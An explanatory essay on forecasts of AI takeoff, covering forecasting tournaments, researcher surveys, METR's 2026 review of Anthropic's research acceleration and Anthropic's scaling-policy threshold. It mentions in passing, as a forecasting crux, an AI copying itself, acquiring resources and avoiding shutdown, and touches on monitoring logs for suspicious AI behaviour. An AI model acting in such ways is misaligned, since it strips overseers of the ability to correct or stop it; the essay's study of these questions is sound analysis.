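| Group | Lowest quarter gave less than | Median | Highest quarter gave more than |
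|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Nearly 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think this is because there was so little evidence to discuss. They note that participants' written explanations rarely used quantitative models and mostly resembled guesses anyone might make. One described an AI that cooled the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wiped out humanity.

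Another explanation is that many participants already knew the main arguments, so hearing them again gave them no reason to update. But a superforecaster who learns that AI experts put the risk eight times as high has a new reason to update, unless the experts' opinion is worthless as evidence. The gap could have lasted through four months of discussion only if each group gave the other's judgment very little weight.

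### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions that would resolve within a few years, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

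| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation treats the results as independent. All four probably happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected. The combined evidence may therefore be little stronger than one row of the table.

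Experts also predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there the experts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI partly because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and optimism happened to be right about AI.

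Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This is evidence for combining forecasts, but it doesn't show that discussion made any of them more accurate.

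The institute had hoped to use accuracy on these questions to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

### Searching for cruxes

In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the best cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

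Neither side moved much toward the other. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Part of the reason is that consistency limits how far anyone can update. If a skeptic whose forecast is 0.12% gives the crux event a 10% chance, their forecast can't rise above 1.2% if the event happens.

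The groups agreed much more about the distant future. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harms would happen, so the speed of AI progress matters more to the disagreement than the estimates for 2100 suggest.

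METR and the institute also looked for disagreements by asking conditional questions. In a pilot study, METR (2025) described several hypothetical results of AI evaluations to 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. It asked how likely a rapid acceleration of AI research would be if these results occurred, and what effects on society would follow.

Conditional questions can reveal disagreements between people who give the same overall forecast. Suppose Hugo and Ines both give a 10% chance to an economic transformation by 2030, and both think it requires AI research to speed up first. Hugo gives the speed-up a 20% chance and thinks a transformation would then be 50% likely. Ines gives the speed-up a 50% chance but thinks a transformation would then be only 20% likely. If the speed-up happens, Hugo should raise his forecast to 50% and Ines should raise hers to 20%. Before it happens,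 they can find out that they disagree about what faster research would do, and discuss why. A study of 18 people is large enough to find such differences, but too small to show whose view is more accurate.

### Paying people to predict each other

The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction, and no forecaster would be alive to collect a reward if it happened. The organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In an earlier test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

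The method works if careful thought brings forecasters closer to the truth and is their best way to guess each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for extinction caused by AI. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 10% but expects the others' median to be 1% can expect a better score for answering 1%. Participants in a future tournament could also start from the published 2022 medians and adjust them slightly, which would bring their answers closer together even if nobody had learned anything.

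A question about other people's answers can also confuse the people who report the results. In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of an expert panel what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match to reality. It first reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and who expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for the rapid scenario while believing it has no chance. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

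### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach many more people than a tournament, though respondents may spend only a few minutes on each answer. The best-known recent example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. According to Sarma and colleagues, that was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

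The survey also asked about the full automation of labor, and the median answer was 2116, or 69 years later. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them. The gap is hard to defend because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job. Many of the answers therefore can't be forecasts from one consistent view of the future.

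Even with the definition fixed, the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey can ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance that the event will happen by a certain year. Framing can't easily explain the 13-year shift, because Grace and colleagues used the same questions in both surveys. A more likely cause is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The surveys didn't follow the same individuals, so they show that the field's opinion changed but not how many researchers changed their minds.

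The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Researchers who think human-level AI is a silly idea have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) raises this problem with the earlier surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Only 31% of those invited responded, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized.

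### Different views of history

Fisher and Severini think people disagree about AI mainly because they have different views of history. They divide people into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who doubt it. In their account, the dispute depends on three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone should try to predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

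The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis looked at much of the same historical data, but Kurzweil saw exponential growth that would continue, while Modis saw the middle of an S-shaped curve that would level off. People have made wrong forecasts with both kinds of curve. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would become a "straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but US use has passed 90%.

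This helps explain why the tournament changed so few minds. A person who expects history to continue much as before will treat a new argument for an intelligence explosion as just another clever theory, while someone who expects acceleration will treat slow progress as a temporary delay.

But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say science can't settle the third question. They themselves cite a study which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, as ideas get harder to find. The feedback models of takeoff compare that decline with the gain from having AI do the research, and both can be measured, though not yet precisely. Their first question matters less than it seems, because AI systems that do useful research will speed up research whether or not philosophers agree that they are intelligent.

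### Opinion in November 2026

By November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that AI can solve very hard problems, but weaker evidence about AI research, where testing an idea can take weeks and thousands of chips, and a computer can't check the result as easily as it can check a proof.

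Others still expected a longer wait. Ege Erdil, one of the critics who had called Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, took part in a debate that Patel published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Even he seems to have shortened his timeline, since Epoch AI had earlier described him as publicly arguing for timelines of several decades.

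AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that collected 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025. When Epoch AI scored the forecasts, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did only slightly worse than those who expected it later. The difference could easily have been chance, so the scores give little basis for choosing between the two groups.

One would expect this if both groups extend the same trends for the next year and disagree about what happens afterward. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found similar agreement about the near future. The median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. If two theories give the same probability to every event before 2028, scores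 from those years can't be used to choose between them.

Skill on short-term questions still shows that a forecaster pays attention to evidence and doesn't exaggerate, and it makes their forecasts of similar events more credible. Someone who has accurately predicted for several years how much AI speeds up research deserves more trust about next year's speed-up than someone who has predicted only elections. But that record comes from a period when people still directed the research, and it may not carry over to a period when they don't. It is also little help in judging forecasts of very rare events, as the two-forecaster calculation showed.

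Questions that take longer to resolve would be a better test, and the tournament's next group resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom would have said by then that AGI exists. If Patel is right about 2030, though, the results will come too late to help anyone decide whom to believe about takeoff.

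## What outside assessors found when they saw internal company data

Forecasters may have to wait years to find out who was right about takeoff, but AI companies already have some of the facts in dispute. In 2026 METR saw a good deal of Anthropic's internal data on how much AI speeds up the company's research, much more than the public saw.

### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

Some people who expect AI to automate AI research soon worry that a company could go through an intelligence explosion without telling anyone. The company would have reasons to keep quiet. Rivals who heard about it might race harder, and foreign spies would try to steal the system. The company's own government might shut the project down, take it over, or demand secrecy to protect a military advantage.

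A project of this size would be hard to hide completely. Satellites can photograph data centers, investors want to know what they are paying for, and hundreds of employees might notice what was happening. But most of these signs are ambiguous. The company could build its data centers before the intelligence explosion began, and a data center that serves customers looks much like one that does AI research. It could keep selling older models to raise money. As AI systems took over more of the research, fewer employees would need to know about it. If one of them went public, many people might dismiss the warning as hype.

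Even the people who raise this worry think complete secrecy is somewhat unlikely, but partial secrecy is much easier. Suppose a company always releases its models six months after its staff start using them. If progress inside the company doubles in speed, the same delay puts the public a year of progress behind at the old pace, rather than six months. Each release then looks like a bigger leap to the public, even though staff saw steady improvement.

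Anthropic had at least one unreleased model of this kind in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. The publicly known models Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 scored 54.8% and 50.3%.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the assessment between August 12 and October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try these models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

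Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as fixing a known software bug, have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR added that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

The main evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

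The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate also depends on choices such as what to assume about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, so a return to a normal pace might account for some of the apparent acceleration.

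According to Mowshowitz, the scores of unreleased internal models made it hard to believe that there had been a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Someone looking only at public models could argue this. The internal scores also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

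METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

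METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, which is 40% of current progress. AI's share of current progress would be 18% if the pace rose to 1.3, and 53% if it rose to 3.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers more ideas to test, the company had a strong incentive to give them more of these chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

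software progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes research labor three times as productive and the company also triples its research compute, software improves three times as fast. The productivity gain alone would make it improve only about 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55). Tadepalli estimates that, after accounting for research compute, AI is responsible for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

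Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for the whole gain. But the difference between gains from AI and gains from added chips still matters for forecasts. If the chip supply stopped growing, better AI could continue to make researchers more productive, but the gains from adding chips would stop.

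### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories speed up. The reason is plausible, since rivals could use an exact account of what had sped up Anthropic's research. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference as METR could, having seen the original evidence.

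The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a reader should trust a review. Anthropic removed nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October 2026. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. The November assessment had large gaps but drew on far more evidence.

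An earlier review shows why access to the underlying evidence matters. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

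That spring, Anthropic had to explain a sudden jump in ability with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage attributing the gains the company could identify to human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved and considered those interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly." Even outside readers who trusted the company's honesty could not check whether its explanation was correct.

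METR also disclosed reasons to doubt its independence. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

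### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a public version and a private one that METR could read. In the public version, according to Brinsa, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

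METR calculated that one indicator in the private version pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two", which was consistent with the company's central estimate but equally consistent with an acceleration of 1.2.

The difference mattered because a factor of two was the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public version left out the company's doubts. Protecting technical secrets does not explain the omission, because rivals could not have sped up their research by learning that Anthropic was unsure whether its own had doubled in speed.

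### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra used the published result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Each step needs a further assumption:

| Quantity | Assumption | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's central estimate is right, and AI is the main cause | 2 times |
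| Software progress | Training compute kept growing at its old rate | 2–3 times |
| Research labor, at first | Labor and research compute matter equally, and only labor sped up | 4–9 times |
| Research labor, today | Faster progress has used up the easy discoveries sooner | About 10 times |

The second row follows from arithmetic. Suppose software and training compute each used to provide half of all progress. If training compute's contribution stays the same, software's must triple to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software used to provide two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widened the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

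The third row uses the square-root formula for labor and computing power, so if research compute stays on its old path, making software progress 2–3 times as fast takes 4–9 times the labor. The last row's figure of 10 is closer to a guess, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. It accounts for the fact that each new discovery takes more work than the one before, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain the faster pace.

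The labor estimate is very sensitive to the starting figure. With the half-and-half split, METR's lower figure of 1.3 implies about 2.6 times the labor in the third row, while its upper figure of 3 implies 25 times. Tadepalli's objection also affects the estimate. A 2.5-fold rise in software progress would require labor and research compute to each rise 2.5-fold if both increased, but would require labor to rise more than sixfold if it increased alone.

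Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said, on average, that they worked about 12 times as fast with the best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who finishes each task 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, or may spend the time saved on less important tasks.

Outside estimates had been much lower. In April, Ryan Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was speeding up research labor by a factor of about 1.55, and calculated that a factor of 4 would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. By that conversion, doubling the pace of progress would take a factor above 4, which fits Cotra's range. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Greenblatt also helped Cotra with the modeling.

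Cotra then argued that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that AI's help grows faster than discoveries get harder, which is a much larger assumption than any in the table. METR's figure describes the speed of progress in one year, but the feedback models also require an estimate of how that speed changes as software improves.

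### When insiders misjudge their own speed

People who use AI every day can badly misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

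If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed in the same proportion, their factor of 12 would be about 8. But they had much better tools and more practice, so there is no good reason to expect the same error. The trial is a reason to distrust the poll, but it can't be used to correct the poll's figure.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the first half refuses, the trial will find a speed-up of only 1.2 times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR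 could not reliably measure how long each task took. By February 2026, METR thought that recent models probably did speed developers up, but it could no longer use the trial to measure by how much.

METR (2026) used a less labor-intensive method. It collected 5,305 records of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times, depending on the employee. People tend to give an agent the jobs it does well, so these figures probably overstate how much faster the employees did their work as a whole.

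AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what workers, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. Suppose Jonas uses AI to make a set of charts in one hour instead of ten. He worked ten times as fast on that task, but if he would never have made the charts by hand, they may be worth less than an hour of his ordinary work. For the same reason, Anthropic's staff could report enormous gains in speed while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

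### What the findings mean for earlier arguments

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop in Bostrom's theory is now large enough to matter. The employees in the Google search example saved 0.05% of their time. At Anthropic, by METR's central estimates, AI is responsible for about 40% of current progress, which is still below Bostrom's crossover, where most improvement comes from the system's own work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

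The finding also bears on whether a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent a software-only explosion. In the formula economists use, a value of −1 for ρ means that research output can never more than double without extra chips. If software at Anthropic is improving 2.5 times as fast, either ρ is higher than −1 or the company has increased its research compute. Tadepalli thinks the company has increased its compute, so the finding does not yet rule out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how fast its research compute grew.

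METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This part of the assessment matters most for takeoff, but it is also the hardest for readers to check because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

The assessment partly supports people who say outsiders cannot know what is happening inside a secret project. Greenblatt had expected that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. But a careful estimate from public data could have come closer. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If coding used to be half of a researcher's work and nothing else got faster, research labor became √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Under Tadepalli's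 formula, software progress would be about 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.5 times if half the new code was padding.

### Checking a verdict without its grounds

An assessor's conclusion is evidence even when readers cannot see the reasons for it. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the assessor was to reach the conclusion if it were false. Suppose Kim thinks there is a 30% chance that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. She expects METR to report a doubling 80% of the time if it has happened and 20% of the time if it has not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the report should raise her probability to about 63%. If she thinks Anthropic's control over the data would make a false report of doubling twice as likely, the ratio falls to 2 and the report should raise her probability only to about 46%.

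To judge that ratio, Kim can look at what the people involved stood to gain. METR's finding went beyond both what Anthropic had said publicly in August and what METR had expected, so neither was simply confirming an earlier public position. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is speeding up.

Kim can also ask how much of the verdict public evidence supports on its own. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several public measures of AI ability, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. It warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's comparison period also began in 2024, so Epoch AI's result cannot confirm a second acceleration in late 2025. METR tests public models itself, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities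 are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Later releases will provide the most useful check. If Anthropic keeps improving at 1.9 times its old rate, its models should gain nearly as much over the next year as earlier models did in two. If the index instead rises at its old rate, the 2026 jump was probably a one-time gain. Anyone can make this comparison without access to Anthropic's records, as long as the benchmarks remain hard enough to distinguish the new models.

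## Acting without the facts: benefits and costs of the discussion

Anyone who waits a year to see whether Anthropic's models keep improving at the new pace will still have to make decisions during that year. Governments have to choose now whether to test new AI systems, restrict them or leave them alone. A rough probability is enough for many of these choices.

### A cheap precaution and an expensive one

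Suppose a government thinks a badly handled takeoff would cost its country $2 trillion. For $100 million it could set up an office to monitor AI companies, which would reduce the loss by 5%, or $100 billion. It could also ban the training of more capable models for a few years. The ban would cost $300 billion and halve the loss, saving $1 trillion. Either precaution is worth its cost if

probability × loss avoided > cost

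The office therefore pays off at any probability above 0.1%, and the ban only above 30%.

| Probability of a badly handled takeoff | Expected benefit of the office | Expected benefit of the ban | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.01 billion | $0.1 billion | Neither |
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 billion | Office |
| 10% | $10 billion | $100 billion | Office |
| 25% | $25 billion | $250 billion | Office |
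| 35% | $35 billion | $350 billion | Both |

If one adviser puts the risk at 0.5% and another at 20%, their estimates differ by a factor of 40, but both should support the office and oppose the ban. Two others who put it at 28% and 32% nearly agree about the risk but disagree about the ban. A long debate that raises an official's estimate from 1% to 10% changes neither decision.

People dispute the other inputs too. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the ban would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.03%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God rational. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives, which makes nearly any precaution seem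 worthwhile. An infinite loss gives no guidance, since it would justify both a ban and a crash program to build safe AI first, if each had some tiny chance of preventing extinction.

The ban also has to reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase it. If they are right, the ban would increase the expected loss, and no probability of catastrophe would be high enough to justify the ban.

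### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. The ability to test AI systems competently will be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, so governments should start building it now. Security measures should depend on what a model can do, even before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs disappear, but governments need years to pass the laws and set up the programs.

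They also recommend choosing observable triggers, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself, that would lead planners to reconsider any policy that assumes a long wait. Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People also disagree about what a milestone means. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, but coding is only part of research, so officials could argue for months about whether AI had reached the study's trigger of automating more than half of AI research.

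A trigger that leads only to a discussion is easy to ignore. Governments could make it harder to ignore by deciding beforehand who must review the plans and how quickly, without committing to a particular response. Even so, if AGI arrives within a few years, Sarma and colleagues expect that events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the RAND study, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. The companies that make those models have a stake in how governments regulate AI. That stake matters less because the study gives reasons for its advice, which readers can judge for themselves, rather than a bare probability they would have to take on trust.

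Forecasts are more useful for planning if they state what people will do in response. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone expects a mission to deflect it, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but canceling the mission for that reason would be a disaster. For asteroids, forecasters can estimate what the risk would be if nobody acted. The reader thought such an estimate was hopeless for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so "no action" has no clear meaning. Sarma and colleagues partly answer this by asking how a forecast would differ under two specific policies. Forecasters then need two clear alternatives, but they don't have to imagine a world without precautions.

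### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

One trigger already in force is the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

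The acceleration must meet two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

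Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple over some period, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the same period would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace of improvement and "what we expect from future models" rather than by what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet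 the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold also covers the trend across models.

Counting expected progress makes sense because a company that waited for benchmark scores to show a faster trend would act only after the research behind it was finished. But outsiders cannot check what a company expects. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also had METR leave out its forecasts for future models. The company has made a safety decision based on a claim that is hard to test, and the public has to trust the company about the evidence.

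Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research and publish its findings subject to outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

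Anthropic later took a more costly step. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases does not by itself slow research inside the company, where the acceleration is happening.

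### What the threshold owes to speculation

Anthropic says it set the threshold because automated AI research could speed up progress so much that every other danger in the policy would develop very quickly. People were making that argument long before anyone could measure such an effect. The second condition also resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 question of whether each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going. The policy separates the pace of progress from the productivity of researchers, as the feedback models do.

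At least the question of whether one acceleration will cause a larger one probably came from the earlier debate, because a company interested only in productivity would have little reason to ask it. The similarities do not prove that the threshold itself came from the debate, since Anthropic's staff could have thought of it while watching AI write their code.

The discussion did not supply the figure of a doubling. None of the feedback models gives a doubling any special importance, since progress can double in speed and then level off. Anthropic had to choose a figure that was large enough to matter and that it had some hope of measuring. Public discussion did improve the definition, which Anthropic clarified in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording about a doubled rate of progress was unclear.

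### Restrictions and public justification

Anthropic can restrict itself for any reason, but a government that restricts other people needs reasons they could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and nobody can explain an estimate of extinction risk that is essentially a guess. This is especially important, they argue, when a policy's burdens are large and fall unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify would hurt the people and companies who rely on them, to prevent a danger they may not believe in.

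Another reader of the essay agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but replied that uncertainty is also a reason to want policies that would help if the risk is high. A government that permits a dangerous technology also exposes people to a risk on the basis of a disputed belief.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for the ban in the example, which only people who put the risk above 30% have reason to support. It is a weak objection to the monitoring office, because a government could justify the office both to someone who thinks the risk is 0.5% and to someone who thinks it is 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates. The real disagreement is therefore about expensive restrictions, and a government that wants one needs much better evidence than a survey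 of opinions.

### Present harms

Officials who spend time and money on takeoff have less of both for existing problems. Sarma and colleagues add that rules written for a speculative danger can discourage useful research and favor large companies that can afford to comply. People tend to underestimate these losses because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. A disaster caused by too little preparation would be much more visible.

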